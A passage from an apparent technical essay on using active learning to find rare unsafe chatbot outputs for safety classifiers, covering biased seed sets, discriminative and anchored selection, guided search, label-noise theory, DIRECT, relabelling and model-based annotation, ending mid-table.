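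Attenberg and Provost (2009) saw something similar on real text in *Toward optimal allocation of human resources for active learning*. One of their test datasets contained posts to online discussion groups, in which other posts outnumbered science posts by about 80 to 1. Uncertainty sampling did well at first, then stopped improving until it had worked through a large number of uninformative posts. During that plateau, groups of science posts were scattered throughout the classifier's ranking, including among the posts ranked least likely to be about science, and their positions barely changed from round to round. A few still hadn't moved by the end, when the classifier scored very well on the overall measure.

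### Where the bias in a seed set comes from

Dasgupta's seed set was random and missed group 2 by chance. When unsafe outputs are rare, the team would have to label too many random outputs to find enough unsafe ones. It therefore has to search for them some other way, and any such search favours some kinds over others.

It is hard to predict which kinds of unsafe output the first examples will miss. If the team knew what its keywords missed, it could search for that too. Silcock and Löwe give the example of a search for news about contraception. "The pill" is too ambiguous to be a useful keyword. "Birth control" looks precise, but the articles that use it are heavily skewed towards Catholic perspectives.

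Red-teaming, in which testers try to provoke a model into unsafe replies, can miss failures the testers don't know how to provoke. OpenAI has used examples written by a language model to start training a moderation classifier, but such examples will mostly cover the kinds of harm someone thought to ask for.

If the same biased search supplies both the training set and the test set, both will lack the same kinds of unsafe output, and measured recall will be too high. Attenberg and Provost describe filters, such as lists of phrases, that cut millions of web pages down to a set in which objectionable ones are less rare. In their experience, these filters caused substantially more bias than human searchers did, because filters are inflexible.

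### An experiment with deliberately biased seed sets

Silcock and Löwe built seed sets that left out known parts of the target class and measured how much of the missing part each selection strategy recovered. They used two collections of text:

- Measuring Hate Speech contains 39,565 social media comments. The target was hate speech against a religious group, which made up 1.34% of the training pool. All the target examples in the biased seed set were comments attacking Muslims. The omitted subgroups were comments attacking seven other groups, including Jews, Christians and atheists.
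- AG News contains news articles on four topics. The target was World and Sports articles together, cut down to 1% of the pool, and the biased seed set contained World articles but no Sports.

Each seed set had 50 target examples and 50 others. Silcock and Löwe then added 100 labeled texts in each of ten rounds, so the final classifier learned from 1,100 texts. In every round, they retrained DistilRoBERTa, a small pretrained language model, from its original weights. They ran each combination 25 times.

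They compared random sampling with eight strategies. Least confidence (ordinary uncertainty sampling) and BALD rely on the classifier's scores. BADGE picks a varied batch but gives more weight to uncertain items. Contrastive active learning picks items whose scores differ from those of similar labelled items. Core-Set and discriminative active learning (DAL) ignore the scores and look for items unlike the labelled ones. The other two are versions of DAL that try to balance the classes. The table gives average results for the biased seed sets.

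| Strategy | Hate speech: recall on omitted groups | Hate speech: recall on the seeded group | Hate speech: F1 | AG News: recall on Sports | AG News: F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random sampling | 17% | 49% | 0.13 | 56% | 0.41 |
| Least confidence | 2% | 10% | 0.06 | 90% | 0.73 |
| BALD | 9% | 23% | 0.10 | 87% | 0.68 |
| BADGE | 10% | 22% | 0.12 | 91% | 0.71 |
| Contrastive | 14% | 20% | 0.12 | 86% | 0.70 |
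| Core-Set | 16% | 30% | 0.10 | 90% | 0.69 |
| DAL | 55% | 53% | 0.16 | 91% | 0.63 |
| Balanced DAL, version 1 | 37% | 34% | 0.18 | 91% | 0.67 |
| Balanced DAL, version 2 | 12% | 29% | 0.14 | 90% | 0.72 |

On AG News, the biased seed set made little difference. Every active strategy found at least 86% of the Sports articles, a higher share than it found of the World articles, which were represented in the seed set. On hate speech, only DAL and the first balanced version found more of the omitted groups than random sampling did.

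DAL found more than three times as much of the omitted hate speech as random sampling, but the differences in F1 between random sampling, DAL and the best strategy were not statistically significant. Ein-Dor and colleagues reported in 2020 that active learning improved recall when it started from a keyword search. As Silcock and Löwe point out, that study measured recall on the whole class, which can rise because the classifier finds more of the kinds it could already detect.

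No strategy produced a good hate-speech detector, and precision stayed below 20% for all of them. DAL's recall and F1 imply a precision of roughly 10%, or about nine false alarms for each hateful comment it caught. Its recall averaged only 17% on whichever religious group it handled worst, though some groups were too small to measure well.

Silcock and Löwe suggest that the results on the two tasks differed because AG News was much easier. Of the unlabelled AG News articles that the classifier placed in the target class, 50–60% belonged there, so a few labelled Sports articles were enough for it to learn the rest of the class. For hate speech, the figure was only about 10%. Detecting unsafe outputs is probably closer to the hate-speech task, since both depend on judging meaning and people can often disagree about how the policy applies.

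### Why least confidence did so badly

Silcock and Löwe attribute this to the missed cluster effect. They argue that the classifier learned from comments about Muslims, confidently scored hate speech against other groups as harmless, and so rarely selected it. Their counts support part of this explanation. Least-confidence sampling selected 69 hateful comments on average, and only 39% of them were about the omitted groups, compared with 64% of the hateful comments in the pool.

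But least confidence selected about 27 hateful comments about the omitted groups (39% of 69). A random sample of 1,000 would contain about 12 hateful comments, roughly eight of them about those groups. The classifier trained with least confidence therefore saw over three times as many of these examples as it would have with random sampling, yet it recognised far fewer comments of that kind than the one trained with random sampling. It also recognised only 10% of hate speech against Muslims, which its seed set did cover. When Silcock and Löwe started least confidence from an unbiased seed set, the classifier's recall was 5%, against 35% for random sampling.

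The biased seed set therefore can't be the only cause. The other 931 labels may have made the classifier worse. Most of them probably went to harmless comments that resembled hate speech, and a small classifier trained on hundreds of those may learn to flag almost nothing. Examples like these helped in Mussmann and colleagues' experiments on duplicate questions, but those classifiers had far more labels and an easier distinction to learn. If this is right, a better seed set would not fix uncertainty sampling on a task this hard with so few labels.

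The study has other limits, most of which Silcock and Löwe acknowledge. The bias mattered on only one of two datasets, so they can't say what kind of task is vulnerable. Their seed sets were extreme, because a real keyword search would seldom miss every example of seven groups. The test set contained just 63 hateful comments about the omitted groups. They tested one classifier with one budget, on English text written by people, not an AI system. They also chose the number of training passes by looking at test results for random sampling, which may have made it look slightly better than it is.

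### How discriminative active learning works

Gissin and Shalev-Shwartz (2019), in *Discriminative Active Learning*, start from the idea that a good labelled set should be impossible to tell apart from the pool. Their method trains a second network, the discriminator, to tell the two apart, and then labels whatever gives the difference away. In Silcock and Löwe's version, one round runs like this:

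1. Convert each text into a vector, using the internal representation that the current classifier has learned.
2. Mark the vectors of labelled texts "labelled" and a random sample of the others "unlabelled". Whether a text is hateful plays no part here.
3. Train the discriminator to predict the mark, and stop when it is right about 98% of the time.
4. Select the five texts that the discriminator most confidently considers unlabelled.
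5. Change their marks to "labelled", even though no annotator has read them yet, and train a new discriminator.
6. Repeat until the batch has 100 texts, send it to annotators and retrain the classifier.

Step 3 stops training early because a large network can learn the marks perfectly. It would then classify every pool text as unlabelled with near certainty, leaving no useful ranking for selection. Step 5 keeps the batch varied because once five texts of one sort count as labelled, similar texts differ less from the labelled set.

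Suppose there are 100 labelled replies and a sample of 1,000 unlabelled ones, in three regions:

| Region | Labelled | Unlabelled | Share unlabelled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weapon recipes | 50 | 10 | 17% |
| Ordinary harmless replies | 50 | 970 | 95% |
| Encouragement of self-harm | 0 | 20 | 100% |

An ideal discriminator would output the shares in the last column. DAL therefore starts with the self-harm replies, even if the classifier gives them all a score of 0.001. After five selections, that region has five labelled replies and 15 unlabelled ones. Its unlabelled share falls to 75%, so DAL moves on to the harmless replies. Five labels are enough for annotators to notice a kind of harm nobody had included.

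A drawback of the method is that a labelled set resembling the pool will, like the pool, be nearly all harmless. On AG News, DAL selected only 83 target articles, compared with 219 for least confidence and 335 for the second balanced version, and it had the lowest F1 of the active strategies.

DAL did much better on hate speech than this reasoning predicts. It selected 101 hateful comments, about eight times as many as a random sample would contain, and 94 of them were about the omitted groups. Making the labeled set resemble the pool can't explain that. Perhaps the classifier's internal representation already separated comments about religion from the rest, so that hate speech against other groups was common in the regions without labels. If so, DAL's success depends on a representation that happens to separate the missing kind of unsafe output.

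The original tests of DAL showed no sign of such an advantage. Gissin and Shalev-Shwartz compared methods on handwritten digits and small photographs, and measured overall accuracy. Uncertainty sampling did better than DAL with small batches, and nearly every method performed about the same when batches were in the thousands.

The class-balanced versions of DAL were meant to keep its breadth while labelling fewer harmless texts. The first splits the pool by whether the classifier predicts a text is hateful, then runs DAL on each group. The second shrinks the larger group to the size of the smaller one before running DAL once. Both make selection depend on the classifier's predictions again. On hate speech, where about 90% of the "hateful" predictions were wrong, the second version selected only 55 hateful comments and recovered less of the omitted groups than random sampling did.

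### Why ignoring the scores is not enough

Core-Set also ignores the classifier's scores, but it recovered only 16% of the omitted hate speech, no better than random sampling. It repeatedly selects the text farthest from its nearest labelled or already selected neighbour, so that every text in the pool ends up close to a labelled one.

Silcock and Löwe don't explain the difference from DAL. Gissin and Shalev-Shwartz had pointed out in 2019 that Core-Set doesn't account for how many texts are in a region, so it favours sparse regions, while DAL is supposed to follow the density of the pool. In a collection of social media comments, the texts farthest from everything else may just be strange, such as strings of symbols or song lyrics, and Core-Set could select hundreds of those before the first hateful one.

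Silcock and Löwe gave the two methods different vectors, which might also explain some or all of DAL's advantage. DAL used the input to the classifier's final layer, which training shapes most directly to separate the two classes. Core-Set used an average over all the words in the text, scaled to a standard length. Only a test of Core-Set on DAL's vectors would settle whether the vectors made the difference.

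Results from another field also count against the density explanation. Wagstaff and Lu (2020), in *Efficient Active Learning for New Domains*, gave several methods a single labelled photograph from a Mars rover and counted how many selections each needed to find all 19 kinds of image in a very unbalanced collection. The fastest method, DEMUD, keeps a compressed summary of everything selected so far and picks the image that the summary reproduces worst. Like Core-Set, it selects for novelty and ignores density. A method that tried to match the distribution of the pool hadn't found the last kind after 1,000 selections.

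So novelty alone can find rare classes when the classes look different from one another, as a night sky does from a wheel track. It works less well when the common class contains many unusual examples, as harmless chatbot replies do. Wagstaff and Lu also found that active learning did not improve overall accuracy on the Mars images, and they note that nobody knows how to tell when the last class has been found. An operator has the same problem with kinds of unsafe output. Silcock and Löwe could calculate recall on the omitted groups only because their data included labels for them. Estimating recall without such labels is a separate statistical problem.

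### Searching near the examples already found

AnchorAL, the method of Lesci and Vlachos, takes nearly the opposite approach to DAL. It limits each round to a small part of the pool that lies close to labelled examples:

1. Train the classifier on the labels so far.
2. Choose ten labelled examples from each class as anchors, spread out so that they differ from one another.
3. Retrieve the 50 unlabelled texts most similar to each anchor, using vectors from a separate language model that stays fixed throughout.
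4. Put the results together, which gives a subpool of at most 1,000 texts when there are two classes.
5. Run any selection strategy, such as uncertainty sampling, on the subpool alone.

Half of the anchors are examples of the rare class, however few there are, so the subpool contains a far higher proportion of that class than the pool does. The anchors change each round, which Lesci and Vlachos hope will draw the search into new regions. Using a subpool also saves time, because the classifier scores 1,000 texts per round instead of the whole pool.

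One of the four tasks was to find products in an agriculture category that made up 0.09% of an Amazon dataset. The methods compared were AnchorAL, uncertainty sampling on a random subset of 10,000 texts, and SEALS, an earlier method that searches the neighbours of every labelled text. Each method started with 100 labels, five of them from the rare class, and had six hours. The scores below add up F1 on the rare class throughout labelling, so they are only useful for comparing methods within a column.

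| Method | Labels collected | Total selection time | Score over six hours | Score at an equal number of labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AnchorAL | 3,700 | 4 minutes | 78.1 | 64.9 |
| Random subset | 3,600 | 29 minutes | 65.0 | 54.3 |
| SEALS | 3,200 | 85 minutes | 65.6 | 63.7 |

Uncertainty sampling on the full pool was so slow that it collected only 475 labels. AnchorAL's lead over SEALS nearly disappears when both have the same number of labels, so most of that lead came from speed. Its lead over the random subset remains. Anchoring matters, because when Lesci and Vlachos replaced the anchored subpool with a random one of similar size, the score in a separate test fell from 73.5 to 33.6. Retrieving 5,000 neighbours per anchor instead of 50 also hurt performance, since the extra neighbours were mostly from the common class. On a version of AG News with Business as the rare class, SEALS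 did slightly better than AnchorAL.

These results don't show that AnchorAL solves the missed cluster problem, because Lesci and Vlachos drew their initial rare examples at random from the class and counted how many more each method found, without checking which kinds they were. If all the unsafe anchors are weapon recipes, their neighbours will mostly be weapon recipes too. A reply encouraging self-harm could enter the subpool as a neighbour of a safe anchor, such as a sympathetic reply to someone in distress. But if the classifier scores it as clearly safe, uncertainty sampling will still pass over it. Running DAL on the subpool might avoid that, though DAL could only choose from texts the anchors had retrieved.

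### Paying people to search

Most studies of active learning don't address how the seed set was collected. Attenberg and Provost ask why a team should not keep using the process that produced it. They propose "guided learning", in which people look for examples of each class, using a search engine and their own knowledge, instead of labelling items that a classifier selects.

Objectionable pages were rare enough to make searching for examples attractive. Attenberg and Provost put the prevalence of the categories that advertisers cared about between one page in 10,000 and one in ten million. In a test with one rare page in 10,000, neither random nor uncertainty sampling could reliably find even one rare page within 10,000 labels. Across six datasets with milder imbalance, a classifier trained on equal numbers of examples of each class found by searching improved much faster per example than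 one trained with active learning. They measured improvement by AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen example of the rare class scores higher than one of the common class.

Finding an example may cost more than labelling one. Attenberg and Provost set the price of a label at 1 and varied the price of a searched example from 0.5 to 16. On the discussion-group posts, the two approaches gave about the same improvement for the money when a searched example cost about eight times as much as a label. In their commercial work, finding several hundred objectionable pages had cost only about twice as much per page as labelling. At that price, the budget for 2,000 labels would buy 1,000 searched examples, half of them unsafe.

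Lesci and Vlachos object that search is significantly more expensive in practice and depends on whether annotators can think of useful keywords. The twice-the-price figure does come from one company and covers only the first few hundred pages, and Attenberg and Provost expect later examples to cost more. The figure also applies to the open web, which has good search engines and a nearly unlimited supply of objectionable pages. The unsafe replies in a chatbot's log could run out much sooner.

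Combining search with active learning can work better than using either alone. Attenberg and Provost tested a rule that starts with search, tracks how much accuracy each unit of spending adds, and switches to uncertainty sampling when the gain drops below a threshold. When search cost eight times as much as a label, the combination reached an AUC in the high 0.90s for much less money than either method alone. Search supplied varied examples of the rare class, and uncertainty sampling then refined the boundary around them. AdSafe Media also used a combination in its system.

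All these comparisons rest on simulated searches. Attenberg and Provost drew examples at random from the known members of each class, so their "searchers" found every kind of objectionable page in proportion to how common it was, giving them an unbiased seed set that no real team can get. Real searchers would return what they thought of and what the search engine ranked highly. If they kept finding the same kind of page, the break-even price could be well below eight. Attenberg and Provost recognise this and suggest tools that steer searchers away from cases the classifier already detects and towards unexplored parts of the class. In practice, an operator could show searchers which of their finds the classifier already flags, and pay more for the ones it misses.

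They also suggest roughly halving the cost by searching only for unsafe examples and assuming that randomly chosen outputs are safe. If 0.1% of outputs are unsafe, a set of 500 presumed-safe outputs has about a 39% chance of including at least one unsafe output. If that output belongs to a kind the searchers missed, the training set's only example of that kind will be labeled safe.

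## What do wrong labels do to the search?

Treating random outputs as safe puts an occasional wrong label into the training set, but annotators' own mistakes add many more.

### How often an "unsafe" label is right

Suppose an annotator catches 90% of unsafe outputs and wrongly flags 1% of safe ones. In a random sample of 10,000 outputs at 1% prevalence, the annotator flags 90 of the 100 unsafe outputs and 99 of the 9,900 safe ones, so only 48% of the "unsafe" labels are right. At 0.1% prevalence, the annotator flags nine unsafe outputs and about 100 safe ones, so only 8% of the "unsafe" labels are right. In both cases, the annotator labels about 99% of all outputs correctly.

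Taking the majority vote of three annotators makes labels much more accurate if the annotators' mistakes are independent. An unsafe output then gets at least two "unsafe" votes 97% of the time, and a safe one only 0.03% of the time. The share of "unsafe" labels that are correct rises to 97% when 1% of outputs are unsafe and to 77% when 0.1% are, but labeling costs three times as much.

Annotators often make the same mistakes because they work from the same policy and find the same replies confusing. If the policy doesn't cover warnings about mixing household chemicals, all three annotators may wrongly flag one. Suppose half of each annotator's false alarms fall on replies that every annotator would flag, and the other half are random slips. A majority vote removes nearly all the random slips but none of the shared mistakes.

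| Prevalence | One annotator | Majority of three, independent mistakes | Majority of three, half of false alarms shared |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 48% | 97% | 66% |
| 0.1% | 8% | 77% | 16% |

Adding more annotators would barely change the last column. At 0.1% prevalence, even a vote that caught every unsafe output and made only the mistakes that annotators share would be right about 17% of the outputs it labeled unsafe. To improve on that, the operator has to clarify the policy or consult someone who understands it better.

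All these figures are for random samples. If active learning finds a batch that is half unsafe, the same annotator's "unsafe" labels are right 99% of the time, because there are fewer safe outputs to flag by mistake. Active learning should therefore make these labels more reliable, provided annotators are as accurate on the selected outputs as on random ones.

### Why the most uncertain items get the worst labels

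That condition usually fails for uncertainty sampling, because many of the outputs that confuse the classifier also confuse people. Suppose annotators mislabel 20% of the safe outputs selected and 20% of the unsafe ones. If half the batch is unsafe, 80% of the "unsafe" labels are right. If only 3% of the batch is unsafe, as can happen when scores are badly calibrated, 11% of those labels are right.

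Labels on ambiguous outputs also carry little information. Let η(x) be the probability that an annotator marks output x as unsafe. Theorists treat the more likely label as the correct one, so the discussion below does not distinguish ambiguity from annotator error. If η is 90%, a majority vote of three annotators picks the more likely label 97% of the time. To reach 95%, a majority vote needs about 65 labels if η is 60%, and about 6,800 if η is 51%.

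Labeling many outputs near the boundary, where annotators are almost evenly split, improves the classifier very little. If η, the probability that an annotator labels an output unsafe, is 51%, a classifier that flags such outputs disagrees with annotators 49% of the time, and one that passes them disagrees 51% of the time. In *Minimax Bounds for Active Learning*, Castro and Nowak describe labels near such a boundary as almost devoid of information. They also note that many practical methods do well with few labels but fall behind random sampling as the number grows.

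An ideal algorithm would give up on hopelessly ambiguous outputs, but it first has to recognise them. According to *Nuances in Margin Conditions Determine Gains in Active Learning* (2021), when the data is spread almost evenly, an active learner can gain from regions where the answer is clear but can't effectively identify the regions it should abandon. Hanneke and Yang partly avoid this problem by estimating how much the labels vary in each region. Their algorithm uses these estimates to limit queries in the noisiest regions, whereas uncertainty sampling has no such limit.

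### How noise changes the number of labels needed

How much noise hurts depends on where it falls. The Massart condition, also called bounded noise, requires every label to be reasonably reliable:

|η(x) − ½| ≥ ½ − β for every output x

where β is below ½. Under this condition, no output's label is wrong more than a fraction β of the time, even right beside the boundary.

Binary search still works here if it allows for mistakes. The ordinary version discards half the line after each label, so one wrong label can ruin the search. Probabilistic bisection instead keeps a probability for every possible position of the cutoff:

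1. Start with every position equally likely.
2. Request a label at the median, the point with half the probability on each side.
3. Multiply the probability on the side that the label favours by 2(1 − β), and the probability on the other side by 2β.
4. Repeat from step 2. When the budget runs out, use the median as the cutoff.

If β is 10%, the multipliers are 1.8 and 0.2. A wrong label pushes the search the wrong way, but later labels can outweigh it. For a closely related algorithm, Castro and Nowak give a bound on the expected excess error, the amount by which the classifier's error exceeds the lowest possible. After n labels it is at most

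√2 × exp(−n(½ − β)²/2)

Reaching an excess error of 0.0001 therefore takes about 120 labels when β is 10% and 1,900 when β is 40%, compared with 13 without noise. The number of labels still grows only logarithmically as the target error shrinks.

The Tsybakov condition is weaker. It lets labels come arbitrarily close to coin flips but limits how many outputs have such labels. For every γ above 0, the share of outputs for which η is within γ of ½ must be at most

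A × γ^(1/(κ − 1))

where A is a constant and κ, which is greater than 1, sets how noisy the boundary is. Castro and Nowak use a version in which the distance of η from ½ grows like the distance from the cutoff raised to the power κ − 1. At κ = 2, η crosses ½ in a straight line. At larger values it is nearly flat around the cutoff, so many outputs are close to coin flips. As κ approaches 1, η comes closer to jumping at the cutoff, and κ = 1 is the Massart case.

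The table gives the best rates for finding a cutoff on a line, and the number of labels each rate implies for an excess error of 0.0001. It omits constants and logarithms, except in the figure of 120, which comes from the bound above with β at 10%.

| κ | Excess error after n labels, active | Excess error after n labels, random | Labels, active | Labels, random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | falls exponentially | n^(−1) | 120 | 10,000 |
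| 1.5 | n^(−1.5) | n^(−0.75) | 460 | 215,000 |
| 2 | n^(−1) | n^(−0.67) | 10,000 | 1 million |
| 3 | n^(−0.75) | n^(−0.6) | 215,000 | 4.6 million |
| Very large | n^(−0.5) | n^(−0.5) | 100 million | 100 million |

Logarithmic factors are hard to determine even for random sampling. According to *Optimal Learning Under Tsybakov Noise* (2026), the best known upper and lower bounds for random sampling under Tsybakov noise differed by a logarithmic factor for decades.

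Castro and Nowak consider κ = 2 the most likely case in practice, because errors in measuring the features blur any sharp jump. Annotators probably have a similar effect, disagreeing more as replies get closer to the limits of the policy. When κ = 2, active learning still needs only a hundredth as many labels as random sampling, but it needs 10,000, compared with about 100 when the jump is sharp.

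Learning a boundary takes more labels when there are more features. For a smoothly curved boundary (one with two derivatives) in ten dimensions and κ = 2, Castro and Nowak's rates imply that active learning needs about three million labels to reach an excess error of 1%, compared with about 30 million for random sampling. Flat boundaries are easier to learn, and Balcan, Broder and Zhang showed in 2007 that active learning can save many labels there too, under suitable assumptions about the data distribution.

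The cutoff examples leave out the labels needed to find a rare class. Hanneke and Yang's bounds for an interval that could be arbitrarily short include them. Without noise, active and random sampling both need on the order of 10,000 labels in the worst case to reach an error of 0.0001. At κ = 2, random sampling needs a million, but active learning still needs only about 10,000, because searching for the interval already required that many. Noise therefore increases the relative saving from active learning up to κ = 2. Beyond that, handling the noise takes more labels than finding the interval, so intervals need about as many labels as cutoffs do.

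If the operator knows that the interval contains at least a share w of outputs, bounded noise is less harmful. The maximum number of labels needed then depends on what Hanneke and Yang call the star number, roughly the number of outputs that an algorithm might have to check one by one. For evenly spread outputs, the star number is about 2/w, or 2,000 when w is 0.1%. The search then needs at most about 2,000/(1 − 2β)² labels, times logarithmic factors. Without those factors, the limit is about 3,100 labels when β is 10% and 50,000 when β is 40%.

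Both noise conditions concern outputs with η near ½. As with selective sampling, that is the wrong boundary for an operator who counts a miss as 100 times as bad as a false alarm and so should flag any output with more than about a 1% chance of being unsafe. But if an annotator wrongly flags 1% of safe outputs at random, even a clearly harmless output has a 1% chance of an "unsafe" label. A classifier that learned these label probabilities perfectly would treat every harmless output as borderline. The operator needs either cleaner labels or a correction for the annotators' error rates.

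### How DIRECT finds one boundary despite wrong labels

GALAXY searches for the places in the classifier's ranking where labels change. It uses ordinary binary search, so wrong labels can easily send it to the wrong place. In the earlier example, the unsafe outputs ended at rank 30. If an annotator wrongly marks the output at rank 532 as unsafe, GALAXY finds a second label change there and uses part of its labeling budget on the surrounding outputs, which are all safe.

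Nuggehalli, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Improved Algorithm for Deep Active Learning under Imbalance via Optimal Separation*, calculate that when a fraction η of labels is wrong at random, GALAXY finds at least one false cut in a round of b labels with probability at least 1 − (1 − η)^(b/2). With 100 labels per round, this lower bound is 39% when 1% of labels are wrong and more than 99% when 10% are wrong.

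Their alternative, DIRECT, looks for a single threshold. The best threshold is the one that makes the fewest mistakes if everything ranked above it counts as unsafe and everything below it as safe. With two classes, one round runs like this:

1. Train the network on all the labels so far and rank the pool from most to least likely to be unsafe.
2. Use the existing labels to mark out a range of ranks that could contain the best threshold. Every labelled output above the range is unsafe, and every one below it is safe.
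3. Label a few outputs chosen at random from that range.
4. For each possible threshold, count how many labelled outputs it would get wrong.
5. Shrink the range by a fixed factor, keeping the stretch whose two ends make the fewest mistakes.
6. Repeat steps 3 to 5 until half the round's budget is gone.
7. Spend the other half on the unlabelled outputs closest to the best threshold found.

Suppose the range covers 1,024 ranks, and DIRECT has 50 labels for the search, in five groups of ten. After each group, it cuts the range to a quarter of its size, leaving 256 ranks, then 64, 16, 4 and finally 1. Suppose the first group includes the wrong label at rank 532, with five safe outputs above it and four below. A threshold just below rank 532 would misclassify the five safe outputs above it, while a threshold near rank 30 would misclassify only the mislabelled output. DIRECT therefore keeps searching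 near the top. Annotators can also work in parallel, because the ten labels in a group don't depend on one another.

DIRECT weights misses and false alarms equally, so it can place the best threshold at the very top of the ranking. This happens when no stretch starting from the top is mostly unsafe outputs, which is likely with a poor early classifier. DIRECT then labels the highest-scoring outputs, which is reasonable at that stage.

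Nuggehalli and colleagues tested DIRECT on image collections, including some from the GALAXY experiments. In the two-class tasks, the common class was about 9 to 100 times as large as the rare one. The most imbalanced collection, wildlife photographs in 14 classes, had about 22,000 times as many images in its largest class as in its smallest. The researchers changed 10%, 15% or 20% of the labels to a different class chosen at random.

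On the house-number task without label noise, DIRECT needed over 80% fewer labels than random sampling to reach the same balanced accuracy. The hardest noise test used 500 rare images in a pool of 50,000. GALAXY did slightly better than DIRECT when all labels were correct, but DIRECT was more efficient once some were wrong. At 20% noise, DIRECT needed over 60% fewer labels than random sampling, while the existing active methods did worse than random sampling.

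That result is impressive because, with 1% prevalence and 20% of labels flipped, only about 4% of the "rare" labels in a random sample are correct. DIRECT's classifiers were more accurate than GALAXY's even though DIRECT collected slightly fewer rare images, so its advantage came from choosing more useful images.

The experiments flipped labels at random, however, which is easier to handle than real annotators' mistakes would be. Clear photographs were mislabeled as often as confusing ones, so the experiments left out the main reason to expect noise to hurt uncertainty sampling, which is that examples near the boundary get more wrong labels. DIRECT's search tolerates scattered mistakes, but no search can correct a mistake that all the labels share. If annotators consistently flag harmless medical advice, DIRECT will put its threshold where their labels change, even if that isn't where safety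 changes.

### When to ask again about an old item

A team can also reduce label noise by paying for a second label for an output, but each repeat label means one fewer new output labelled. Lin, Mausam and Weld, in *To Re(label), or Not To Re(label)*, argued that classifiers often do better with more examples, each with a single noisy label, though relabelling is extremely important in some cases. They found that relabelling helps more when the budget is small, the noise is moderate and the family of classifiers is more complex.

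The choice is easier when one class is rare, because the team can relabel only the outputs that an annotator has marked unsafe. Take the annotator from the start of this section, 1% prevalence and 3,000 labels, and assume independent mistakes:

| How the team spends 3,000 labels | Outputs read | Correct "unsafe" labels | Wrong "unsafe" labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| One label each | 3,000 | 27 | 30 |
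| Three labels each, majority vote | 1,000 | 10 | 0.3 |
| One label each, then two more if the first is "unsafe" | 2,890 | 26 | 0.6 |

The third approach keeps nearly all the correct labels and removes nearly all the wrong ones, and it requires about 4% more labels per output. But nobody rechecks the "safe" labels, so the unsafe outputs that the first annotator missed stay in the training set as safe examples. Only about three outputs are affected here, but they may all be of a kind that annotators tend to overlook.

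Lin, Mausam and Weld (2016) found in *Re-Active Learning* that uncertainty sampling can get stuck when it is allowed to relabel outputs. It may select a labelled output right next to the classifier's decision boundary. The new label usually agrees with the old ones, so the classifier doesn't change, the same output remains the most uncertain, and uncertainty sampling selects it again. This happened often in their experiments.

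One fix is to add a measure of how much the existing labels disagree, so that an output with five matching labels no longer looks uncertain. The weight on this measure is hard to choose. If it is too high, the method never relabels anything, because an output with no labels always scores highest on this measure.

Lin and colleagues propose another approach, called impact sampling, which asks how much a label could change the classifier:

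1. Retrain the classifier as if the next label for an output were "unsafe", and again as if it were "safe".
2. Count how many predictions change in each case.
3. Combine the two counts into a score, and request a label for the output with the highest score.

One version of step 3 averages the counts, weighted by how likely each label seems. Another uses the larger count, because a classifier trained on noisy labels can be badly wrong about which label is likely. The method also adjusts for outputs that already have several matching labels. If two annotators have marked a reply unsafe, a third label can't change the majority, so its immediate impact is zero. The method therefore calculates the impact of reversing the majority and divides it by the number of labels needed to reverse it.

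Impact sampling would probably recheck many "unsafe" labels when the class is rare, since reversing the label on one of ten unsafe examples changes a classifier more than reversing the label on one of 1,000 safe ones. It beat uncertainty sampling and other baselines in Lin and colleagues' experiments. But it needs two rounds of training for each candidate, so they compared only two or seven candidates at a time. Even that would be slow with a large neural network.

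*ActiveLab* (2023) reports stronger support for relabelling than the earlier, more sceptical findings, and attributes the difference to better methods for choosing what to relabel. In its experiments, relabelling seemed vital once more than 20% of labels were wrong, even with a large unlabelled pool. The 20% figure is a poor guide for rare classes, because an annotator who is wrong about only 1% of outputs can still produce "unsafe" labels that are mostly wrong. A team should therefore decide whether to relabel based on the error rate among the "unsafe" labels.

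Relabelling only helps if a second annotator might give a different answer. Hanneke and Yang's theory assumes that relabelling an output always gives the same label, so their algorithm collects labels for similar outputs instead and uses the majority label. This can correct an isolated mistake, but a misunderstanding of the policy will affect the labels of similar outputs too. Fixing that requires a different check, such as OpenAI's label audits or the expert labels Google has used.

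### When a language model does the labelling

A language model is attractive as an annotator because it can label far more outputs than people can, but it may make the same mistakes as the classifier it is helping to train.

Ng, Lim and colleagues (2026), in *General Hazard Detection*, let a model label part of its own training set. Their vision-language model, which takes both images and text, checks photographs of roads, building sites and warehouses against written safety rules. One round works as follows:

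1. The model judges whether each photograph follows a rule, breaks it or has nothing to do with it. In the first round it does this with two different prompts.
2. People label the cases where its answers conflict or its confidence is low.
3. The model's own answers become the labels for the rest.
4. The system compares each of these photographs with the groups of human-labelled examples. It lowers the confidence attached to the model's answer if the closest group has a different label.
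5. The model trains on both sets of labels.

Ng and colleagues report that this cut manual labelling by more than 65%, with performance comparable to training on human labels alone. Violations made up 16% of their labels, so they were far more common than unsafe chatbot replies. They calculate the saving as the share of training examples that the model labelled, so wrong labels count as savings too.

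The same division of labour could be harmful when the class is rare. In the earlier table of score bands, a calibrated classifier scored 98,460 of 100,000 outputs below 0.1, and 196 of those were unsafe. If the system automatically labelled all 98,460 safe, 99.8% of the labels would be right, but almost a fifth of the 1,000 unsafe outputs would enter the training set as safe examples. Training on them would make the classifier even more confident in its mistakes. Annotators would not catch these errors, because they see only the outputs the classifier is uncertain about.

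Comparing a model's answers to two prompts catches some errors, but the answers can agree and still be wrong because they come from the same model. Comparing each case with human-labelled examples is a better safeguard because it adds outside information, but it does little to catch kinds of harm that are missing from those examples.

Using a separate language model as the annotator avoids training the classifier on its own answers, but the two may still miss the same unsafe outputs. Both may have learned from similar text, for instance, or rely on the same obvious words to recognise harm. Suppose the classifier catches 800 of 1,000 unsafe outputs and the annotator catches 900. If their mistakes are independent, the annotator catches about 180 of the 200 that the classifier misses. If the annotator's 100 misses are all among those 200, it catches only 100 of them.

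The annotator's overall recall is 90% in both cases, so an operator can't detect the overlap from that figure. The operator should instead measure the annotator's recall on unsafe outputs that the classifier scores as safe, using labels from people who know the policy well. The same test is worth running on human annotators, particularly if they can see the classifier's score while labeling.

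## What goes wrong when the classifier's confidence is miscalibrated?

Even with perfect labels, uncertainty sampling can choose poor examples to label if the classifier's scores are wrong. The damage depends on how the errors are spread over the pool, because a selection rule uses only the order of the scores or their distance from 0.5, and some errors leave both unchanged.

The effect of miscalibration is easiest to see in log-odds, z = ln(p/(1 − p)), which most classifiers compute before converting them to a probability p. A probability of 0.5 has log-odds of 0, 0.99 has about 4.6, and 0.01 has about −4.6. Uncertainty sampling picks the outputs whose log-odds are closest to 0. The table shows how two errors affect four outputs.

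| True chance of being unsafe | Score if log-odds are doubled | Order of selection | Score if log-odds are 4.6 too high | Order of selection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
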